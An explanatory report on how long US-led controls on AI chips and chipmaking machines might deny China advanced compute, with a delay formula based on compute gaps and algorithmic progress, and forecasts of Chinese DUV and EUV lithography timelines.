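# How long compute chokepoints must hold under different AI safety strategies

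## What is a compute chokepoint, and what would it mean for one to hold?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. A compute chokepoint is a step in the supply chain for those chips where there are so few suppliers that a buyer they refuse has no substitute. In the main case today, the United States and a handful of allies refuse to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

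Proposals for governing AI often start from chips because chips are physical, whereas an algorithm or a trained model fits on a drive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three useful properties of compute: it is detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, since a seller can withhold an advanced chip; and quantifiable, since engineers can count the operations a training run uses. Compute stays excludable only while few firms can manufacture advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this window is narrowing.

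In February 2026, two US committee chairmen asked the government to press allies to restrict "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously", Business Standard reported. By that definition, an item stops being a chokepoint once China can make it.

### How companies make an AI chip

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. The leading US designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which rely on other firms to manufacture their chips. Designers need specialised software that simulates a circuit and turns it into manufacturing instructions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that US firms held 96% of the market for this software in data from about 2021, but cautions that design may be hard to monopolise. The Chinese company Huawei already designs its own AI chips.

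A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. This takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines. The hardest step is lithography, in which light transfers the circuit pattern from a mask onto the wafer. The industry labels each generation of chip with a "node" such as 7 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means smaller features, so more transistors fit on a chip.

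Two kinds of lithography machine matter here:

- Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. The best of them, called immersion machines, use a layer of water to sharpen the light. They can reach 7 nm if the fab prints one layer in several exposures, which is slower and spoils more chips.
- Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the newer type, and fabs use them for the finest features. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress, describes a laser that hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns to plasma and gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which near-perfect mirrors direct onto the wafer.

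The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV. It relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Fabs also need machines that etch the wafer, deposit thin films on it and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the market for these machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP about sales of chipmaking tools to China, estimates that these four companies and ASML together hold 80–85% of the whole equipment market.

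TSMC, a Taiwanese company, runs the most important fabs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, produces at 7 nm, a node TSMC reached in 2018.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds data and feeds it to the processor quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply it in quantity. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

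High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were tighter constraints than wafer fabrication in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four US designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both that year, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. A wafer leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before, so a refusal at any of these steps would affect deliveries within months.

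### What suppliers can refuse

Governments can deny a country three different things:

- finished chips, including the memory that goes into them;
- the machines that make chips;
- the parts, servicing and know-how behind those machines.

Controls on AI chips, the machines that make them, and the parts for those machines depend on one another. McGuire, who helped develop US export controls, told Congress that the power to restrict AI chips is "contingent on China not being able to make those chips itself". Controls on machines protect the controls on chips, and controls on parts protect the controls on machines, but each can fail at a different time.

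Refusing to sell chips works quickly, but supply can return just as quickly if one government changes its policy. Buyers who expect a ban can also stock up. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls blocked those sales, according to Epoch AI.

Machines are different because they keep working after sales stop. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, concludes that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. But low yields and scarce memory limit how many of those dies become working AI chips. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecasts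 that China's output of AI chips in 2026 will be 1–2% of that of US companies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, as Nvidia grows faster. Past machine sales therefore leave China with a small supply of AI chips that no new ban on chips can remove.

Ending servicing could shorten that tail. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers. But Chinese fabs have been preparing for a cut-off by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The effect might therefore be weaker than McGuire expects.

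A country can build its own version of a machine and still depend on imported parts. China has reportedly begun low-volume production of its own immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that delays there have capped this year's output. ASML also depends on a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss, for its critical optics, and has told investors that it could not stay in business without them.

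Know-how is the hardest thing to contain, because nobody can take it back once it has leaked. It spreads through people, hacking and second-hand machines that engineers take apart. According to the AI Futures Project, sources inside China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The prototype has yet to produce a chip, and the same forecasters would still start from an estimate of the late 2030s for Chinese EUV machines at commercial scale.

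Even among chipmaking machines, chokepoints fail at different times. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese firms' market share rose between 2019 and 2024 by eight percentage points in tools that polish wafers and by six each in etching and deposition tools, but hardly at all in lithography.

### The denial period and the delay bought

People who ask how long a chokepoint will hold may mean the denial period or the delay bought. The denial period is the number of years that suppliers actually keep a country from buying or making advanced AI chips in large numbers. The delay bought is how much later that country reaches a given AI capability because of the denial.

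A chokepoint can deny a country chips for much longer than it delays that country's AI progress. Suppose that suppliers refuse a country all advanced chips for a denial period of ten years. If its developers can use chips they bought earlier, older machines and more efficient training methods, they might reach each new capability only one year later than they would have with free access to chips.

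Neither is the same as the lead, the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. For any given capability, the three dates that matter are:

- *L*, when the leader reaches it;
- *R*, when the rival reaches it under denial;
- *R₀*, when the rival would have reached it without denial.

The lead is *R* − *L* and the delay bought is *R* − *R₀*, so

lead = delay bought + (*R₀* − *L*).

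The last term is the gap that would have existed without the chokepoint. If the leader gets there in January 2030 and the rival in July 2031, the lead is 18 months. If the rival would have got there in July 2030 with unrestricted access to chips, the chokepoint caused 12 months of that lead, and the last term is the other 6.

We can observe only the lead, because *R₀* is counterfactual. So far, years of denial have coincided with a lead of months. The United States has obstructed China's access to EUV machines since 2019 and to advanced AI chips since 2022. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

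It is harder to tell how much of that lead the controls caused. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute partly to export controls and partly to limited capital, which would have held them back anyway. But if Chinese labs would have been ahead without the controls, then the controls delayed them by more than the length of the lead.

The delay may also change over time. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China can for now match the largest US training clusters by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips made for the Chinese market and domestic chips. According to the paper, this would stop working once a single model needs millions of chips. If so, the later years of a long denial would set China back more than the early ones. The argument assumes that training will keep requiring more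 chips and that China won't find a way to train with fewer.

### How a chokepoint ends

One way a chokepoint can fail is that the suppliers sell. They have strong reasons to do so. China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of their revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Sales can happen even while controls remain in place, because a government may leave an older but capable machine off the list, or buyers may hide behind front companies. IAPS describes Huawei using networks of affiliates to get DUV machines that the rules would have barred it from buying under its own name.

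A chokepoint can also fail if the target makes the restricted product itself. CSET and the House committee disagree about whether controls make this happen sooner. CSET thinks they have accelerated China's effort, because fabs that cannot buy foreign tools have to buy domestic ones and help improve them. The committee replies that Beijing set out to replace foreign tools in 2015, well before the broad controls, and may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. It adds that denying Chinese fabs equipment could leave domestic toolmakers with fewer customers to learn from. Both could be right about different tools. Before the controls tightened, Chinese fabs had little reason to risk using a domestic lithography machine when they could buy a better one from ASML. Now they have a reason, but a lack of customers is only part of what makes an EUV machine hard to build.

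The third is that chips come to matter less. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and CSIS expects China to pursue such methods because they weaken the controls. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese labs were narrowing the gap through efficiency, although US agencies accused six Chinese companies of closing it by training on American models. This kind of ending is easy to miss because the controls stay in force and no banned chips cross a border, even though each chip withheld holds developers back less.

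### Four strategies that need time

Four strategies for making advanced AI safe rely on a chokepoint, and they would use the time for different things:

- Buying time for alignment research: a leading developer spends part of its lead on learning how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
- Enforcing a pause: governments agree to stop developing more dangerous AI and use their control of chips to prevent covert projects.
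- Deterrence by threatened sabotage: states threaten to disable any rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement that its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
- Keeping frontier capabilities from spreading: governments and companies keep the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, away from those who would misuse them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sort the possibilities differently. Their four scenarios are:

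- Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and eventually use them, potentially for decades;
- US National Project, in which the US government races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI development globally;
- Light-Touch, in which private companies carry on with little intervention, much as now;
- Threat of Sabotage, in which rival powers hold one another back.

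Barnett and Scher favour the halt and consider the other three unacceptably dangerous.

Two of Barnett and Scher's scenarios closely match strategies. Their halt is a long pause, and they describe Threat of Sabotage as similar to MAIM. The others do not match because Barnett and Scher classify scenarios by who is in charge of AI development, whereas the strategies differ in what the time is for. Buying time for alignment research has no scenario of its own. It could happen within a US National Project, but that project also seeks a decisive advantage over every other country, which alignment research does not require. It could also happen during a short domestic pause, which Barnett and Scher treat as a possible early stage of the halt. Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities is likewise a task within several scenarios. Light-Touch matches no strategy because it describes what happens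 if governments adopt none of them.

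## How much time does a lead in chips buy?

The length of the delay depends on how large the compute gap is and how fast the denied country closes it. The country may get more chips each year, and it needs fewer of them as algorithms improve.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose a capability needs *F* units of compute today and the denied country has only *C*. Its compute grows by a factor *g* each year, while algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a factor *a* each year. After *t* years the country has *C* × *g*ᵗ units and needs *F*/*a*ᵗ. It reaches the capability when these are equal:

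*C* × *g*ᵗ = *F* / *a*ᵗ

This is the same as (*g* × *a*)ᵗ = *F*/*C*, and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

Take a country that has a tenth of the compute it needs and can't get any more, so that *g* = 1. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10 units today will need 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two. The country gets there in about 2.1 years. Other values give these delays:

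| Growth in compute per year (*g*) | Algorithmic progress per year (*a*) | Delay for a tenfold gap | Delay for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold gap. Halving the rival's compute adds nearly eight months if *g* × *a* is 3 and two months if it is 60, whether the rival had a fifth of what it needed or a fiftieth.

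Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. That corresponds to a *g* × *a* of about 3 to 10.

If *F* is the compute that the leader uses to reach the capability today, *t* is the leader's whole lead over the rival. To get only the delay caused by denial, replace *F* with the compute that the rival would have had without denial. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10, but the rival would have had 50 without denial. If *g* × *a* is 3, the lead is 2.1 years. Denial accounts for 1.5 years of it, and the other 0.6 would have existed anyway.

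The gap can also widen during a long denial. If the forecast for Huawei in the previous section is right, the gap between its capacity and Nvidia's will grow from 19-fold in 2025 to 45-fold in 2027. With *g* × *a* at 3, the lead would rise from 2.7 years to 3.5, so more than doubling the gap adds about ten months.

*C* should be the compute that one project can use, which may be quite different from the national total. If the lagging country's government puts all its chips into one project while five companies share the leading country's chips equally, a tenfold national gap is only a twofold gap between projects.

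### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The delay depends heavily on *a*, and estimates of *a* vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. With a tenfold gap and no growth in chips, the delay is 25 months at the low end of that range and seven months at the high end.

Ho and colleagues (2024), whom Barnett cites, estimated roughly 3 by comparing how well language models from different years predicted standard passages of text. Scher (2025), whom Barnett also cites, got much higher figures from how little compute later models used to match earlier models' benchmark scores.

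The results differ partly because predicting text is only part of what models learn. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. The pretraining loss measures the model's error in the first stage. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心 on data that OpenAI and Anthropic released, compares three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. A study of text prediction alone would find almost no progress between them. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, so better methods don't explain all of the gain in scores.

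The other reason is that later models can need less compute to train because their developers copied earlier ones. Estimates based on benchmark scores include this reduction as progress, while a researcher measuring how fast new ideas arrive would exclude it. If a country denied chips can still copy models, the higher figures are probably more relevant to it.

The rate may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much, and larger training runs may explain some of the fall in loss. But if *a* does rise partway through a denial period, the remaining delay shrinks. A country facing a tenfold gap would wait 2.1 years with *a* at 3,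 but only 1.5 years in total if *a* rose to 10 after the first year.

### Gains that need scale

Some algorithmic improvements help mainly developers who already have a lot of compute, even when others can read the same paper. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. With invented numbers, Davidson illustrates how this design could make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

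Estimates of *a* from frontier companies may therefore be too high for anyone with fewer chips. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it tried its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain. With no growth in chips, a tenfold gap lasts 1.9 years at the higher rate and 2.5 years at the lower rate.

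Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because their training runs don't grow much between measurements. A user with a thousandth of the frontier's compute could lose a lot more.

### Do frontier models still need the most chips?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer argued in December 2026 that people can now infer less about a model from its compute than they assume (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also published the pretraining losses of Claude models going back to 2023. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and outsiders had tended to overestimate the amount. Kaplan thinks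 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, around 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. If CSIS is right that China can for now match the largest US training clusters, China could complete a run of this size.

Some models may be exceptions. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5. Developers also need chips for more than the final run, including experiments and generating training data, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A denied country might therefore have enough chips for the final run and still fall behind because it can't do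 enough of the research leading up to it.

### Would fewer chips slow down research?

The formula treats *a* as independent of *C*. If researchers need chips to find better methods, then denial reduces both, and the delay is longer than the table shows.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries took. It lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware, then asked which improvements researchers could still have made under a cap on either.

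Many of the 36 algorithmic innovations took little compute to develop. The 2017 experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some needed many chips for a short test. A cap on total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware.

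Improvements may come to require more compute. Among those that took a non-negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Chinese labs have far more than 1,000, but an individual university group may not have that many.

The study also counts only published experiments. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed labs such as OpenAI, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Barnett also points out a bias in the other direction, since researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner.

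Failed attempts could matter a great deal. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes research as people proposing ideas and using chips to test them. It uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By that formula, a country with equally good researchers but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast. If the leader cut the compute requirement threefold in a year, this country would cut it about 1.5-fold. Without more chips, it would need almost six years to close a tenfold gap, compared with 2.1 years at the leader's rate.

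Barnett and Tadepalli could both be right. A lab with few chips can run almost any one of the experiments on Barnett's list, but it can't try as many ideas as a lab with many chips, and it doesn't know beforehand which ideas will work.

### What copying does to the delay

The six-year figure applies only to a country that has to discover everything itself, which China does not. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett's 2025 study found in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself. The real share is probably lower, because companies tend to cite their own work. Published research lets a country denied chips progress at close to the leader's rate without repeating the leader's failed experiments.

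Unpublished methods can also leak. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that if companies agree to limit their models but keep doing research, they would accumulate unused methods that a rival could steal all at once. At threefold progress a year, the theft of two years of unused methods would immediately cut *F* to a ninth of its value.

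Distillation is another way to catch up. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves it from having to work out good answers by itself. If this reduces the compute it needs by a factor *d*, the delay becomes

*t* = ln(*F* / (*d* × *C*)) / ln(*g* × *a*).

With *g* × *a* at 3 and a tenfold gap, a *d* of 3 shortens the delay from 2.1 years to 1.1. Distillation can't reduce the delay to zero or help the follower overtake the leader, because the follower needs access to the leader's model before copying it.

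tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data and those that derive from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may have a large effect and US companies could do something about it. They also point out that the present gap is a poor guide to what would happen if US companies slowed down. A follower that relies on copying would have less to copy, whereas one with strong methods of its own would keep going.

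A country that steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) doesn't need to train the model, so the formula doesn't apply, whatever *F* is. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and that the weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte. The country gains the stolen model's capability immediately, however large the gap in chips. But chips still limit how many copies it can run, and it has to train to get a better model.

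### The gap between US and Chinese models

If the United States has about ten times China's compute, as Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025, the formula gives a lead of 25 months when *g* × *a* is 3 and 14 months when it is 7.5. Epoch AI has measured an average lead of only seven months.

Measurements from 2026 mostly point to a smaller gap. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones rather than directly comparing China with the US, but Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also found a four-month gap between Chinese open-weight models and the US frontier.

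Some other reports measure the gap in test scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. The four-month gap on Epoch AI's index is 8 points, only about 5% of the best models' scores in late 2025. The same number of points also represents less time than it used to, because scores are rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

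Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, and US companies released models that scored 148 in January and 152 in May. The gap is eight months compared with the January model and four compared with the May one. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

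These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its version of the index. In early December, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A comparison of public models therefore misses a lag of at least two months between Anthropic's internal and public models. The true gap between the countries could be wider than the public one, but by less than this lag if Chinese labs also hold models back.

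Adding two months to the average raises the lead to only nine months, well below what the formula gives with *a* at 3. Algorithmic progress may be nearer the top of the published range. With a tenfold gap, a seven-month lead implies a *g* × *a* of about 50. Chinese labs may also concentrate their chips on a few large projects while US companies spread theirs over more competing models and more customers, which would make the gap between projects less than tenfold.

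Copying may instead explain the shorter lead. It would have to cut the compute that Chinese labs need to about a third to shorten the lead from 14 months to seven, or to about a fifth to shorten it from 25 months to seven. Nobody has measured the saving well enough to say whether it is that large. If it is, US companies could at least double their lead by preventing copying, without the government denying China any more chips.

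## When could China make its own advanced AI chips?

If suppliers keep refusing to sell to China, the growth of its compute (*g* in the formula for the delay) will depend on how many AI chips it can make itself. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, but Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says all of China's 7 nm production uses ASML's DUV machines. China needs its own immersion DUV machines to expand this production without ASML, and its own EUV machines to make much better chips.

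In June 2026 the AI Futures Project published one of the few detailed forecasts of when China will have domestic immersion DUV and EUV lithography machines. In the forecast, success means large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on the DUV machines and 5 nm chips on the EUV machines, so making a few good chips in a laboratory doesn't count.

### Using ASML's history as a yardstick

The forecasters measured how long ASML and its customers took, then assumed that China would take as long. They made this comparison in two ways.

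The whole-industry method measures the time from the start of work on a technology to its commercial use, and adds it to the year China started. For immersion DUV, the full calculation is:

1. Nikon delivered the first DUV research machine in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018. That took 30 years.
2. China's effort began in 2002 with the founding of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), its main lithography company. Adding 30 years gives 2032, the early end of the range.
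3. For the late end, the forecasters count from the first commercial DUV machine instead. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. SMEE had its first in 2011, and adding 27 years gives 2038.

The global effort to develop EUV began with a research consortium in 1997, and TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV machines 23 years later, in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, but serious development may have begun only around 2021. If China also took 23 years, it would reach the same stage in 2038 counting from 2015, or in 2044 counting from 2021.

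The machine-to-machine method matches China's best machine to the most similar ASML machine and measures how long ASML took to advance from there. In 2025 SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with ties to Huawei. The forecasters think it is similar to ASML's machines of 2007. From then, it took eight years for ASML to ship a machine capable of 7 nm and 11 years for TSMC to begin commercial 7 nm production. At the same pace, China would reach 7 nm between 2033 and 2036. China's EUV prototype, also from 2025, resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5 nm production.

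| Milestone | Whole-industry method | Machine-to-machine method |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial 7 nm production on domestic immersion DUV | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Commercial 5 nm production on domestic EUV | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The machine-to-machine ranges are narrow because they reflect uncertainty only about which dates to compare, on the assumption that China will move at ASML's pace. The forecasters define success as commercial production with a capable machine, but the 2033 date marks only the machine's shipment.

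The result depends a lot on which ASML machine best matches China's prototype. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The same method gives 2044 if China's prototype is at that stage, or 2035 if it is closer to the full prototype that ASML had in 2010. The forecasters reject the 2010 match because the Chinese machine relies mainly on foreign parts.

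### What a single precedent can show

ASML's history shows that a machine can work for years before fabs can use it profitably. By the forecasters' count, ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A Chinese prototype is therefore weak evidence that volume production is near.

ASML's case alone can't show how much development time varies, and it leaves out Canon and Nikon, which failed where ASML succeeded. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the late ends of the ranges are too early, because China might never succeed, and that China could save a lot of time by avoiding ASML's dead ends.

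At ASML's pace, China would begin commercial EUV production 12 to 14 years after its 2025 prototype. At twice that pace, production would begin in 2031 or 2032, and at half that pace, around 2050.

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China could be faster:

- Its engineers know which approach works and can use leaked know-how. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that step.
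- The state has money and a clear goal. Its main chip investment fund has $48 billion to spend in its current phase, and lithography is an explicit target.
- Chinese fabs may want more than 100 EUV machines a year for AI chips, whereas ASML's early customers wanted tens.
- AI could write some of the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and simulate some experiments, although engineers would still have to run many physical tests.

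Other differences from ASML could make China slower. ASML bought optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both already world leaders, whereas many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research. One missing part or material is enough to delay a fully domestic machine, and Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, even for the main types of DUV.

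ASML also had better customers to learn from. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and tested its machines on their own wafers. Chinese fabs have less experience making advanced chips, and they have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them. SMEE built a 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none of them.

Most of China's advantages would shorten the research stage. But ASML took ten years to get from a full prototype in 2010 to 5 nm production in 2020, mostly because it had to make the machines reliable and fast enough. Knowing that tin works as a light source wouldn't have saved much of that time. More money and more willing customers might have saved more, so China probably won't make its own advanced chips well before 2037 unless Beijing requires its fabs to use unfinished machines.

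### Faster and slower forecasts

In a March 2026 interview, Patel expected China to have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 "for sure". It might then be making around 100 a year, though Patel called this number a wild guess. Patel also expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to make many. ASML took five to seven years to get from EUV machines that worked in the lab to mass production in a fab. If China takes as long, Patel's view implies volume production in 2035–2037, only slightly earlier than the AI Futures Project's machine-to-machine range.

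The bank UBS is also optimistic about DUV and pessimistic about EUV. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines between about 2028 and 2031, but thinks it is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. UBS compares China's current abilities to ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. If China took as long, it would mass-produce them in about 2041.

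In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Christophe Fouquet, speaking as chief executive in April 2025, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. In June 2026 NewKerala quoted Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but volume manufacturing within a decade is unlikely.

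Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect much faster progress. In June 2026, they gave an 87% chance that a Chinese fab would use EUV in volume production before 2033 (*Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*). To do this with its own EUV machines, China would need to develop them about one and a half times as fast as ASML did. But the question's title doesn't require Chinese machines, so a fab using imported ones might count if the Netherlands allowed sales again.

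Some other Metaculus questions are easier to satisfy. The forecast for *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) rose from 80% in September 2025 to 90% in June 2026. A firm could market a machine long before any fab made chips with it at a profit. Metaculus's estimate for when China "acquires domestic EUV" was May 2027, earlier than the Chinese government's target for a first working chip. The AI Futures Project warns that a single prototype might satisfy one of Metaculus's EUV questions.

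The RAND Forecasting Initiative, another public forecasting project, instead used measurable thresholds, asking whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and EUV machines that could process at least 90 an hour before 2030. RAND also put such questions to a panel of experts. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, the experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

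Much of the disagreement about EUV comes from different definitions of success:

| What counts as success | Date or probability | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype produces EUV light | Early 2025 (achieved) | Reuters |
| The prototype makes a working chip | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (people close to the project) | Reuters |
| China has working machines but few of them | 2030 | Patel |
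| A Chinese firm markets a machine | 90% before 2033 | Metaculus |
| A Chinese fab uses EUV in volume, perhaps on imported machines | 87% before 2033 | Metaculus |
| China develops EUV machines of its own | Unlikely before 2036 | UBS, via TrendForce |
| Fabs make 5 nm chips commercially on domestic machines | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

A working chip in 2030 is compatible with commercial production in 2038, since ASML's development had a similar gap. The 87% forecast is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's dates unless many of the forecasters expect imports.

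For DUV, definitions explain less of the difference between the forecasts. Patel and UBS forecast when China can build immersion machines in quantity, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when fabs will use them for commercial 7 nm production. But only three years passed between ASML's first 7 nm-capable machine and TSMC's 7 nm production. If Chinese machines could do 7 nm from the start, the same gap would move Patel's 2030 to about 2033, near the early end of the AI Futures ranges.

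### Chinese lithography in late 2026

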